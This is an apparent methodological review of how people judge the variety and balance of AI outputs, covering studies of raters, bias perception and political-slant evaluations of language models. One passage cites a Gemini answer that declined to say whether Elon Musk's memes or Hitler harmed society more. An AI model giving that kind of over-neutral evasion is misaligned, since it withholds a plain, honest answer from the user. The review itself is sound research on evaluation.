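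This is good evidence that a panel of ten people can tell five different ideas from five versions of one idea, but it doesn't show how well a single rater would do, or whether a panel would notice that one model's outputs are slightly more repetitive than another's.

Tevet and Berant also asked some raters about either variety of content or variety of form. The question about content gave correlations of 0.84, 0.67 and 0.75, almost the same as the general question. Ratings of form should have been unrelated to the answer key, because the writers had to vary their wording in both kinds of set, but the correlations were 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40. Tevet and Berant concluded that people can't effectively rate separate aspects of variety. That may be too harsh, because the word-sequence measure shows that the wording did differ somewhat between the two kinds of set. Replies were the only case in which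 people's ratings of form followed the content much more closely than that measure did.

### Sets generated at different temperatures

In another test, Tevet and Berant used sets of ten responses written by language models. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and again had ten people rate each set. This time the word-sequence measure correlated with temperature more strongly than the human ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 versus 0.69 for story endings, 0.89 versus 0.81 for replies and 0.91 versus 0.79 for dialogue.

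Tevet and Berant took this as a sign that temperature mainly changes the wording. For a story about a neighbour's house on fire, most endings at a low temperature were simply "It was a fire." At a high temperature, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Nonsense like this adds new word sequences but no new ideas. (The models were GPT-2 and another from 2019, both very weak by current standards.)

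Temperature causes variety but doesn't measure it, so people whose ratings track temperature less closely aren't necessarily worse judges. The result also depends on the type of correlation. Tevet and Berant's main results used rank correlation. When they used linear correlation instead, human ratings of replies had a correlation of 0.77 with temperature, while a measure of word overlap had only 0.60 because it was already high at low temperatures.

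People did better when they compared two sets of five responses to the same prompt. They picked the set generated at the higher temperature 88% to 90% of the time, about as often as the automatic measures. The automatic measures also improved considerably on story endings, perhaps because differences between prompts no longer mattered. Tevet and Berant therefore reached no firm conclusion about whether comparing sets is better than rating them one at a time.

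They concluded that people should judge whole sets instead of pairs of responses. Having people rate the similarity of every pair in a set cost three times as much, and the resulting variety scores correlated less with temperature (0.74 instead of 0.81). The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the pairs came from sets of five responses and the whole sets had ten.

### Poor quality and ratings of variety

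Before these tests, Tevet and Berant ran a pilot study with graduate students in language processing. The students gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, and found it difficult to rate sets of more than ten responses. Tevet and Berant gave no figures for either finding, but they took both into account when designing the main tests. They had workers rate the quality of one response before rating the set's variety, and told them to ignore quality when rating variety. If some workers failed to ignore it, that would help explain the temperature results, because high temperatures produced both variety and nonsense.

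Quality can also affect judgments of variety through the instructions raters receive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, tested a system that switches between two versions of a model as it writes: a base version, which writes varied but poor text, and an aligned version, which has been trained on human preferences and writes better but repetitive text. Four computer science students compared sets of three responses from the combined system with sets from the aligned version alone, for 20 prompts each from the NoveltyBench and WildChat collections.

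| Judgment | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the aligned version (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality of the combined system (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| Combined system more varied overall | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| Combined system more varied in format | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| Combined system more varied in content | 77.1% | 58.4% |

Raters were instructed to choose the other set as more varied if a set was too poor for its variety to be judged. Wang and colleagues had tried to match the two systems on quality by adjusting their settings until they scored nearly the same on an automatic measure. But the aligned version needed a high temperature to be competitive on variety, and in a published example one of its emails breaks down into gibberish halfway through. The students noticed a difference in quality that the automatic scores did not reflect. Because of the rule, some of the aligned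 version's losses on variety may have been losses on quality.

The WildChat results fit this explanation, since the gap in quality and the combined system's lead on content were both smaller there. A rate of 58.4% means winning on fewer than 12 of 20 prompts, which could easily be chance. At a given level of quality, the combined system also scored as more varied on most automatic measures, so the students were probably right about the direction of the difference, though its size is much less certain.

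The students' agreement about variety was 0.268, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Since most answers favoured the combined system, two students would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance, and a score of 0.268 means that they agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed more, at 0.485, when choosing the most creative of the six responses.

These sets were also fairly easy to read. Wang and colleagues chose prompts with shorter responses and left out a third collection, of stories, because they thought comparing sets of such long texts would be too demanding.

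### Naming the attribute and counting

The most informative test with images comes from Albuquerque and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used a golden set to try out different questions. The golden set covered ten concept-attribute pairs, such as flowers and colour, animals and background, or buildings and style. For each pair, an image model produced three sets of eight pictures. For flowers, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third showed eight kinds of flower in eight colours.

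Annotators compared two sets at a time. When the question didn't name the attribute, they answered correctly 30.0% of the time for sets of four pictures and 26.7% for sets of eight. Random guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. When the question named the attribute, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. When annotators also had to count the different values of the attribute in each set before answering, accuracy for sets of eight reached 77.9%.

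When no attribute was named, annotators knew only that the pictures showed flowers, so a sensible answer could be wrong according to the answer key. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they were guessing.

| Sets compared | Right answer for colour | Answer if the rater judges kinds of flower | Answer if the rater judges all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses in eight colours, and eight kinds of red flower | The roses | The red flowers | Unclear |
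| Eight kinds in eight colours, and eight kinds of red flower | The eight-colour set | Equal | The eight-colour set |
| Roses in eight colours, and eight kinds in eight colours | Equal | The set with eight kinds | The set with eight kinds |

A perfectly careful rater who judged variety by kinds of flower would get all three comparisons wrong, and one who judged it by every visible difference would get one or two right. A mixture of such raters might produce the average of about 30%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the question was ambiguous, but little evidence of how well people perceive variety.

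(Albuquerque and colleagues contradict themselves about the right answers. They write that the set with eight kinds in eight colours should count as more varied than the red flowers, and then that the two should count as equal. The table assumes that they meant to call it equal to the roses. Annotators could hardly have reached 82.5% if the scoring had followed the mistaken sentence.)

Larger sets may be harder to judge because there are more pairs to compare. Four pictures form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so a rater who relies on an overall impression has many more chances to miss a repeat. Counting makes the rater go through the pictures one by one. Annotators' final answers mostly followed from their counts, with a correlation of 0.88.

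The golden set had only 30 comparisons, three for each of ten pairs, so a score of 53.3% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way. Having more annotators judge the same comparisons would not make up for the small number of attributes. Naming the attribute raised scores for sets of four by 52.5 points, which is far too large a gain to be chance. The gain of about 25 points from counting is less certain, although it makes sense given how counting works.

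Some of the remaining errors may not have been errors of perception. The chairs described earlier, for example, were supposed to differ in material but looked alike. Raters may also have had trouble recognizing architectural styles. Albuquerque and colleagues gave the same comparisons to versions of Google's Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the annotators. Nearly all the mismatches between Gemini and people involved buildings. The researchers suspect that recognizing styles such as baroque and romanesque depends on a rater's cultural background, in which case counting wouldn't help raters who don't know the styles.

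### The comparison of five image models

Albuquerque and colleagues then used the counting version to compare five image models on 86 concept–attribute pairs, such as apples and colour. They had a language model suggest the pairs, telling it to leave out anything involving people, and removed five that seemed ambiguous. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about attributes such as gender, which may be harder to judge from a picture than an apple's colour.

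Each model produced 20 images per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Twenty annotators gave 24,591 answers, including those from the pilot. Some comparisons must have had fewer than five annotators or been left out, because the five per comparison that the researchers describe would have required 43,000 answers.

Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, in that neither was significantly worse than any other model. Two older models, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, were not significantly better than any other. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only 24 randomly chosen prompts, some of the differences between models disappeared.

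The ten sets of eight were all drawn from the same 20 images, so they weren't independent samples of a model's output. Each image appeared in four sets on average, and any two sets shared about three images. The sampling error depends on the 20 images, however many sets the researchers make from them, so the result for any single prompt is weak evidence about the model. The overlap doesn't undermine the overall ranking, because the researchers combined all the answers about a prompt into one result before testing the difference between models.

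Agreement between annotators was above 0.8 for every pair of models, much higher than in most studies of text. The instructions probably explain much of this, because they told annotators to count the values of one attribute and base their answer on the counts. People who follow the same procedure tend to agree even when they are wrong, and on the golden set the annotators' answers differed from the key about one time in five.

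The procedure also ignores evenness, so a set with seven red apples and one green apple counts as equal to a set with four of each.

The researchers also checked how often the Vendi score, described in the previous section, matched the annotators' choice of set. They left out comparisons that annotators had called equal, so chance would give a 50% match. The score matched the annotators' choice about 65% of the time overall, and about 80% of the time in the quarter of comparisons where the annotators' counts differed by more than four. It was poor at identifying sets that annotators considered equal.

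These figures shouldn't count for or against the annotators, because the score used embeddings that describe the whole image, whereas annotators had to ignore everything except one attribute. Albuquerque and colleagues tried to focus some of the embeddings on the attribute by combining each image with a question about it, but this did not work consistently better than using the irrelevant question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" When the score and the annotators disagreed, the images may have differed in something that the annotators were right to ignore.

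### Deciding whether two texts are different

The hardest part of judging the variety of texts is often deciding what counts as different. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, tested this by having 22 professional annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half of the annotators judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different. The other half were given a definition that depended on the type of prompt. For advice, for example, responses were different if they expressed different viewpoints.

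The table gives the agreement within each group.

| Type of prompt | General definition | Definition for that type |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Several correct answers | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Random choice, such as rolling a die | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Practical problem | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Factual question open to different perspectives | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Creative writing | 0.26 | 0.33 |
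| Advice or opinion | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| All pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Each type had only 15 pairs, so small differences between the columns mean little. Overall, the specific definitions did not improve agreement, and the majority answers of the two groups were very similar. People apparently share a sense of what matters for most of these prompts without an explanation.

Creative writing is the exception, and the definition didn't solve the problem. Under it, responses were the same if they shared key creative elements "such as tone, genre, point of view, theme, structure, etc.", but it didn't cover poems that share a theme and differ in structure. Jain and colleagues give two four-line love poems, one with images of spring and the other with images of the ocean, as an example of different responses. A reader could just as reasonably judge them to be the same, since both are sentimental love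 poems. Raters given a list of features have to decide which ones matter, which they don't have to do when the question is only about colour.

Raters also need to understand what they are comparing. Jain and colleagues dropped the mathematical problems from their analysis because several annotators said they didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether two solutions used different strategies.

Disagreements about whether two responses are the same can have larger effects on the count for a whole set. Jain and colleagues counted the distinct responses in a set by grouping any that a model judge had called the same. If response A matches B, and B matches C, all three count as one response, even if the judge considers A and C different. A single mistaken "same" can therefore merge two large groups. Human judgments could cause the same problem if they were grouped this way.

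In *Diversifying Content Generation for Commonsense Reasoning with Mixture of Knowledge Graph Experts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reported the variety of texts as a count of distinct meanings. One of their tasks was to explain why a statement such as "Piano is a kind of sport" makes no sense. Sets of three explanations written by people had 2.60 distinct meanings on average, compared with 2.15 for sets sampled from a model of the time by a standard method. Such counts are easier to interpret than a rating from 1 to 5, but they still depend on how the rater decides whether two texts have the same meaning.

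### Threads of comments

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate sets of ten comments on YouTube videos. The annotators scored each set from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including diversity, representativeness and naturalness. The test covered 30 videos. Some sets contained real comments, and others came from one language model or from several. For some generated sets, the researchers gave the models themes or kinds of reaction to write about, which they had found by grouping real comments.

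The annotators judged comments from several models with assigned themes to be about as diverse as real comments, but less natural. They consistently gave low ratings to comments from a single model without assigned themes. But when Tripto and colleagues applied automatic measures to the full collections of comments for each video, the real comments were the most varied in meaning, wording and tone.

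The annotators may still have been right about the sets they saw. Tripto and colleagues found that small sets of comments from several models, or with assigned themes, could match or exceed the variety of real comments, but lost variety faster as they grew. Ten comments might all differ even if the next hundred would mostly repeat them. The researchers also chose the ten comments in each set to be representative and similar to what a viewer would see first, so the sets weren't random samples. Ratings of such sets help predict how a visitor will experience a page, but they are a poor guide to the models' full output.

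Representativeness is especially hard to rate. An annotator can see diversity in a set of ten comments, but one who has seen only those comments has to guess whether they are representative, because that depends on what people would generally say about the video.

### Why the results differ

An ambiguous question best explains the worst results. In Albuquerque and colleagues' test, naming the attribute raised accuracy by 52.5 points for sets of four pictures and 26.6 points for sets of eight, a larger effect than any other change in these studies. Yet asking specifically about content made almost no difference in Tevet and Berant's test. This is probably because Albuquerque and colleagues designed their golden set so that a different attribute would suggest a different answer, whereas Tevet and Berant's sets all had varied wording and differed mainly in content. Naming the attribute should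 help most when a set varies in one respect but not in another, as when a model writes about doctors of many nationalities who are all men.

When the attribute was named, raters were 29 points less accurate on sets of eight pictures than on sets of four, and counting recovered most of the loss. The evidence for text is less direct. Tevet and Berant based their limit of ten responses per set on a pilot with short responses, and the limit for whole stories is probably lower.

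The difference between content and form explains why people did better than automatic measures in one of Tevet and Berant's tests and worse in the other. Measures of word overlap count any change in wording, including changes that people consider trivial. They are more accurate than people if the developer cares about wording, but less accurate if the developer cares about ideas.

Some of the spread in these results comes from reporting different statistics. Tevet and Berant's high correlations are for the average of ten ratings, while the low agreement in Wang and colleagues' study is between individual students. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.27, the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.79. The two results are compatible with each other and with the agreement of 0.45 among the five people who compared sets of commonsense sentences in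 a study described earlier. However, averaging wouldn't remove a shared preference for well-written sets.

Whether the outputs are texts or images seems to affect agreement less than the kind of task does. None of these studies asked raters the same question about both, so a direct comparison isn't possible. But agreement about pairs of texts ranged from 0.26 for creative writing to 1.00 for questions with one correct answer, a much bigger gap than the one between texts overall and images. People can judge the variety of texts consistently when it is clear what makes two of them different. Pictures of apples are easier to judge consistently mainly because everyone already knows the names of the colours.

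## Judging balance and bias

If a question about balance doesn't name a target, raters who count perfectly can still give different answers because they have different targets in mind. For example, they don't all agree about what share of engineers should be women, though they do agree about the colours of apples.

### One count and three targets

Suppose a model draws ten engineers, three of them women. One rater thinks women and men should appear equally often. Another wants the pictures to match the national workforce, where, say, 15% of engineers are women. A third has no stated target but compares the set with the engineers at the office, 30% of whom are women.

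| Target | Women expected in ten pictures | Verdict on a set with three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 5 | Too few women |
| National workforce (15%) | 1.5 | Too many women |
| The rater's office (30%) | 3 | Balanced |

Whether the set is closer to equality or to the workforce depends on the measure. Its 30% is closer to the workforce's 15% than to 50% in percentage points, but slightly closer to 50% in log-odds (a distance of 0.85, compared with 0.89).

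The set also can't show which target the model meets. A model that draws women half the time would produce three or fewer in 17% of sets of ten, and one that draws them 15% of the time would produce three or more in 18%.

Real studies can also support opposite verdicts. In Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), men were overrepresented in the image results for most of the jobs examined, but the results were more mixed than the workforce. According to HR Dive, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but one gender predominated in only 21% of the image searches. The same results can therefore fairly be criticized by someone who wants pictures to match the workforce and welcomed as more balanced by someone who wants equal numbers.

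### The target raters use when nobody gives them one

Raters seem to rely on the proportions they expect, even when the question isn't about balance. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) showed crowd workers sets of eight search images for various occupations and varied how many of the people were women. Participants picked an image for a business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the set matched the search term.

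Neither task mentioned gender, but participants preferred sets that fit the stereotype. In the fitted model, for an occupation that is 90% men, changing the set from two women to six more than halved the odds of a higher rating from a female participant. For an occupation that is 90% women, the same change multiplied those odds by about 3.5.

Men and women did not differ reliably in their ratings. For an occupation split evenly between the sexes, participants had no reliable preference between all-male and all-female sets, so they apparently wanted the pictures to match the occupation and didn't favour either gender in general.

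The pictures themselves may explain some of the preference. Many images of female construction workers, for instance, were sexualized caricatures. Kay and colleagues adjusted for how the chosen picture rated on qualities such as professionalism and competence, but not for the other seven pictures in the set.

In this study, the targets that participants supplied for themselves were close to the real workforce shares. Their estimates of the share of women in each occupation accounted for about 72% of the real variation. Seeing a set also changed these estimates slightly. Some participants estimated the shares, saw an altered set two weeks later and estimated again. Changing that set from no women to only women raised the second estimate by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

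A rater's gender may affect their answers to some questions but not others. *Feminist Social Vision*, a 2022 review by Oswald and Adams, describes an experiment in which people saw groups of faces for half a second. The more men a group contained, the more sexist people thought it was, and male and female participants gave similar answers. But *An Image of Society* (2021) reports that people's own gender and race affected how they experienced image results for occupations. That study asked about their sense of belonging in the occupation, which is more personal than whether pictures fit a search term.

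### Asking directly about bias

In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) asked about bias more directly. They showed 280 people in the UK, the US and India grids of nine images and asked which keywords best described each grid. They then told participants that the images came from a search engine, named the search behind each grid, and asked how objective the results were, from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective). The results for "smart person" and "aggressive person" showed mostly men, and those for "warm person" and "anxious person" showed mostly women. The table shows how many participants answered 4 or lower, which the researchers counted as "not objective".

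| Search | Participants who rated the results "not objective" |
|---|---|
| Hot air balloon | 10% |
| Aggressive person | 21% |
| Anxious person | 21% |
| Smart person | 25% |
| Warm person | 33% |

Two thirds of participants did not report a problem even with the most criticized grid. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of women, were less likely to call the "smart" and "warm" results subjective. Each extra point on that scale lowered the odds by 54% for "smart" and 40% for "warm". Benevolent sexism had no reliable effect for the other three searches, and hostile sexism had none for any of the five.

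Otterbacher and colleagues concluded that more sexist people are less likely to recognize gender bias. But a participant could notice that nearly all the "smart" people were men and still call the results objective because they expected it. People whose keywords matched the real searches for "smart" and "warm" had higher sexism scores on average, which suggests that more sexist participants saw the same thing in the pictures as everyone else but compared it with a different standard. Asking participants how many of the nine people were men would have separated the two explanations.

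### Judging how much women and men talk

Expectations may also affect the estimate of the share itself. Cutler and Scott (1990), in *Speaker sex and perceived apportionment of talk*, recorded the same dialogues with speakers of the same sex and of different sexes, then asked listeners how much of the talking each speaker did. The first speaker actually spoke 53.7% of the words on average. According to the passages quoted in *Finding Her Voice* (2017), listeners gave these estimates of the first speaker's share:

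| Sex of the first speaker | Other speaker of the same sex | Other speaker of the opposite sex |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 49.5% | 55.2% |
| Man | 50.0% | 47.8% |

In mixed dialogues, listeners thought a woman's share of the talk was 7.4 points larger than that of a man who spoke exactly the same lines. They overestimated women who spoke first by 1.5 points and underestimated men who spoke first by 5.9 points. Because the two speakers' shares must add up to 100%, they also overestimated the women who spoke second by 5.9 points. On average, they overestimated women's share in mixed dialogues by nearly 4 points, so the fact that three of the four estimates are too low doesn't show that listeners mainly underestimated men.

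Male and female listeners both rated women's contributions to mixed dialogues as greater than men's. Cutler and Scott thought that misjudgments of how fast people speak and attitudes about who ought to be talking might both contribute. The effect was stronger when the lines themselves seemed to belong to a woman. The study used only four dialogues, so other scripts might have given a somewhat different figure.

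An error of 4 percentage points can reverse a verdict when the true shares are close. *Sex doesn't matter* (2005) analysed a large collection of transcribed conversations and found that men talked for 5% to 6% longer than women in conversations with each other. Women's share was therefore just under 49%, and a listener who overestimated that share by 4 points would conclude that women talked more. Raters who judge how evenly a model divides a dialogue between two characters could make the same mistake, although a program can count the words instead.

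### Partisans watching the same news

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) is the best-known evidence that people with opposing views see opposite biases in the same material. In the study, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. Much of the coverage dealt with Israel's responsibility. Sixty-eight students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

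| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative about Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

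Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues proposed two causes. Partisans might agree about what a programme contained but compare it with different ideas of the truth, so a viewer who believes one side is almost wholly to blame will consider an even-handed report unfair. Partisans might also perceive or remember different content, and their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest that they did.

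Both causes seem to have played a part. The two sides still disagreed strongly about bias after the researchers adjusted for the content that students reported, so the standard of comparison probably mattered too. But the adjustment may exaggerate the standard's importance, because students' rough percentages are an imperfect measure of what they saw, and adjusting for them would remove only part of any difference in perception.

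Nobody counted the references independently, so it isn't clear which side was closer to the truth. The neutral students answered more like the pro-Israeli students, but this was due to those who knew little about the conflict. Neutral students who knew as much as a typical partisan gave ratings of bias about midway between the two sides. Among partisans, those who knew more tended to perceive more hostile bias (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41), so choosing well-informed raters would not necessarily reduce the effect.

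People don't always see media coverage as biased against their own side. In a telephone survey of 160 voters before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, Vallone and colleagues tested reactions to specific articles several times and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants still had strong feelings about the candidates.

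Dozens of later studies have found the effect on other issues. In Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis, the average correlation was about 0.3, which is moderate. In a 2004 experiment on genetically modified food, Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart found that opposing partisans remembered similar content but classified it differently, with each side labelling more of it as hostile to its own position. If that is typical, disagreement often begins when people classify individual statements, so tallying those statements would not remove it.

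The stated source also matters. In 2004, Gunther and Schmitt found the effect when they presented a text as a newspaper article but not when they presented it as a student's essay. It's hard to say in advance whether a chatbot's answer is more like the article or the essay.

### Bias as a difference in treatment

So far, bias has meant that a share misses a target. People also call a model biased if it treats two groups differently. To check for this, a rater has to compare two shares. Suppose a model writes forty reference letters and calls some of the candidates "brilliant".

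| | Called brilliant | Not called brilliant |
|---|---|---|
| Women | a = 6 | b = 4 |
| Men | c = 18 | d = 12 |

The difference in treatment is

a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here it is 6/10 − 18/30 = 0, so the model praised women and men at the same rate. A rater who compared only the six brilliant women with the eighteen brilliant men would wrongly conclude that the model favoured men in its praise. (The model may still have written too few letters for women, which is a question about the share of women.)

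Sampling error is also larger for a difference than for a single share. With ten letters for women and thirty for men, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points. Forty letters would be far too few to show reliably that a model praises men 20 points more often than women.

### Seeing a difference that isn't there

David Hamilton and Robert Gifford published the classic experiment on such judgments in 1976. Participants read 39 statements, each describing something a member of group A or group B had done. The groups were identified only by letter, so participants couldn't hold prior stereotypes about them.

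| | Desirable acts | Undesirable acts | Share undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 31% |

The two groups behaved equally well, but participants attributed about half of the undesirable acts to group B, though the correct share was a third. They were nearly right about the desirable acts. Their answers imply that about 40% of group B's acts were undesirable, compared with 25% of group A's. Psychologists call this kind of error an illusory correlation.

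Hamilton and Gifford attributed this to distinctiveness. Group B and undesirable acts were both uncommon, so their combination stood out and was easy to remember, as in the experiments on availability. A second experiment partly supported this explanation. When desirable acts were the rarer kind, participants overestimated how many of them group B had performed, so they weren't simply suspicious of small groups.

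Other psychologists have shown that the same result can arise without any special memory for rare combinations. In 1991 Klaus Fiedler argued that people lose some of the information they are given and learn less about the smaller group because they see fewer examples of it. Suppose readers start out judging each group as if they had already seen five good acts and five bad ones from it. After reading the statements, they would estimate that 36% (13/36) of group A's acts are bad, compared with 39% (9/23) of group B's. The smaller group looks worse because readers have less evidence to move them away from an even split.

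Random errors that are equally common for both groups wouldn't produce this difference. If readers misremembered 10% of all acts as the opposite kind, about 35% of each group's acts would appear undesirable.

Eliot Smith, also in 1991, proposed that people respond to the difference between the numbers of good and bad acts, which is ten for group A and five for group B. Craig McGarty and colleagues argued in 1993 that participants who hear about two labelled groups assume the labels must mean something and look for a difference between the groups. These explanations are compatible. The 2020 experiment on positive and negative words described earlier is also some evidence against distinctiveness, because participants' memory for the words didn't predict the size of their errors.

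If a model writes 26 stories about male surgeons and 13 about female ones, and makes the same small share of each group incompetent, a rater may think the stories portray the women as less competent. Even a rater with no prejudice against women could make this mistake. If competent surgeons were the minority in both groups, the error should favour the women.

People also give too little weight to some cells of a two-by-two table. In 1963 Jan Smedslund found that nurses judging whether a symptom was related to a disease relied heavily on the number of patients who had both. Edward Wasserman and colleagues reported in 1990 that people deciding whether one thing causes another give most weight to cases where both are present and least to cases where both are absent. A rater asked "Does the model call women brilliant?" may therefore think mainly of the six women the model called brilliant and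 neglect the twelve men it didn't.

This habit is often sensible in daily life. Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen have argued that when two things are rare, seeing them together is better evidence of a connection than seeing neither. But a rater with a complete output set can calculate the exact difference between the groups from all four counts, without guessing which cases are informative.

### People as judges of political slant

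Political slant in language models is hard to judge because people disagree about the target, how to classify statements, and what counts as equal treatment. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 questions to 24 models on topics including the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They asked Americans whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymized answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

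Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents from both parties thought nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Respondents perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average did not differ reliably from neutral.

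Hall reports a later round, using models released by late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Raters scored every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and they placed Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, furthest left. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models.

This pattern differs from the one in the study of news from Beirut, where partisans disagreed about the direction of the bias. If each party had seen bias against its own side, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right. Partisanship seems to have affected the amount of slant people saw more than its direction.

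Agreement between the parties is good evidence of how people perceive the answers, but it doesn't show that the models missed an objective midpoint. Both groups may have judged the answers against current American politics, and people in another country could have rated the same answers differently. Hall argues that contested political questions have no ground truth. If so, nobody could build a reference set of perfectly unslanted answers.

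People rated the models' answers as less slanted and higher in quality when the models were told to be neutral. But how slanted an answer seems doesn't show whether it is accurate. As an example of neutrality taken too far, Hall cites an answer from February 2024 in which Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

### Models as judges of political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, using their own models as judges. OpenAI's test had about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. The judge scored one response at a time for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. Its judge compared the two responses to assess whether the model had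 treated both requests with equal care.

| Test | Judges | What they judged | Result for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Members of the public | Single responses, shown side by side | Average perceived slant |
| OpenAI | A language model | One response at a time | Average bias score |
| Anthropic | A language model | A matched pair of responses | Share of pairs that were even-handed |

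In all of these tests, the researchers combined many smaller judgments instead of having anyone judge a whole output set, so the judges didn't have to remember or average anything.

Whether raters judge responses singly or in matched pairs affects which biases a test can find. Suppose a model writes a confident essay for one side of a dispute and a hesitant one for the other. Each essay may look acceptable alone, but the difference is obvious when raters see both. Researchers who score responses one at a time can still find the difference by comparing average scores for left-leaning and right-leaning prompts, if the scores capture confidence. Judging matched pairs also makes equal treatment the target, which suits disputes about values better than disputes in which one side has the facts wrong.

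Hall accepts that tests judged by models are cheap to repeat but argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, because a model might overlook biases it shares with the answers it judges and the public has little reason to trust the result. Hall also points out that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the Americans in the study. This is a strong objection if the aim is to predict public opinion, but if there is no ground truth, the difference doesn't show that the models were wrong.

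Anthropic reported that models from different companies agreed with one another about the pairs more often than human graders did. This shows that the models' judgments had little noise, but they could still share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such a bias when models classified news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They were also poor at recognizing content at either extreme, correctly identifying 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content.

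A judge that places everything slightly too far to the left would make a neutral model look left-leaning. In a matched pair, the same error would affect both responses and largely cancel out. But pairing can't correct for a judge that recognizes one side's bias more readily than the other's.

### When disagreement is part of the answer

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise and average their ratings. This makes sense for a question such as how many of ten engineers are women. Averaging is less suitable when a developer wants people with opposing views to accept a model's answers, such as in an election guide, because the developer then wants to measure what each group thinks and an average can conceal it.

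The average rating of the Beirut coverage depends on the mix of raters. A panel with equal numbers of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students would have given an average of 4.8, almost exactly "fair", although the typical student on each side thought the coverage was biased. With the actual numbers of partisans in the study, the average would have been 4.0, without any student changing their opinion. Neither average shows that the two sides disagreed about the direction of the bias.

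Separate results for each group make such cases easy to distinguish. If Democrats and Republicans both call an answer neutral, it is acceptable to both. If Democrats think it leans right and Republicans think it leans left, the average may be the same, but neither group is satisfied. The slant studies offer some hope that one answer can satisfy both, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. (These were ratings of individual answers, so people may also have called answers unslanted because they liked them.)

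Two groups with very different ideas of the truth may both object to a wide range of coverage, including some that clearly favours one of them, so complaints from both sides are not evidence of balance. Approval from both sides does not make an answer accurate either, since a vague answer may offend nobody.

Some disagreements between groups still include factual errors. The partisans in the Beirut study could reasonably differ about what fair coverage would look like, but one side recalled that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable and the other recalled 26%. If they agreed on what made a reference unfavourable, someone could count the references and see how far off each figure was.

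## Designing questions, displays and rater panels

Counting the references to Israel would settle the factual part of that disagreement, because it replaces one large judgment with many small ones. Researchers can ask raters to score a whole set of outputs or compare it with another set. They can also break up the judgment in the same way, by asking raters to count something before answering or to classify each output separately while a program calculates the share in each category.

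### Four ways to ask

| Task | Example | Error it removes | Error it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the set | "How varied are these pictures, from 1 to 5?" | None | Aggregation error, and different ideas of what each score means |
| Compare two sets | "Which set is more varied in colour?" | Most differences in how raters use a scale | Sampling and aggregation error from a second set |
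| Count, then answer | "How many colours does each set have? Which has more?" | Most aggregation error | Blindness to whatever the count leaves out, such as evenness |
| Classify each output | "Is this doctor a woman?" | Aggregation, comparison and reporting error | Borderline cases forced into yes or no, and repetition that nobody sees |

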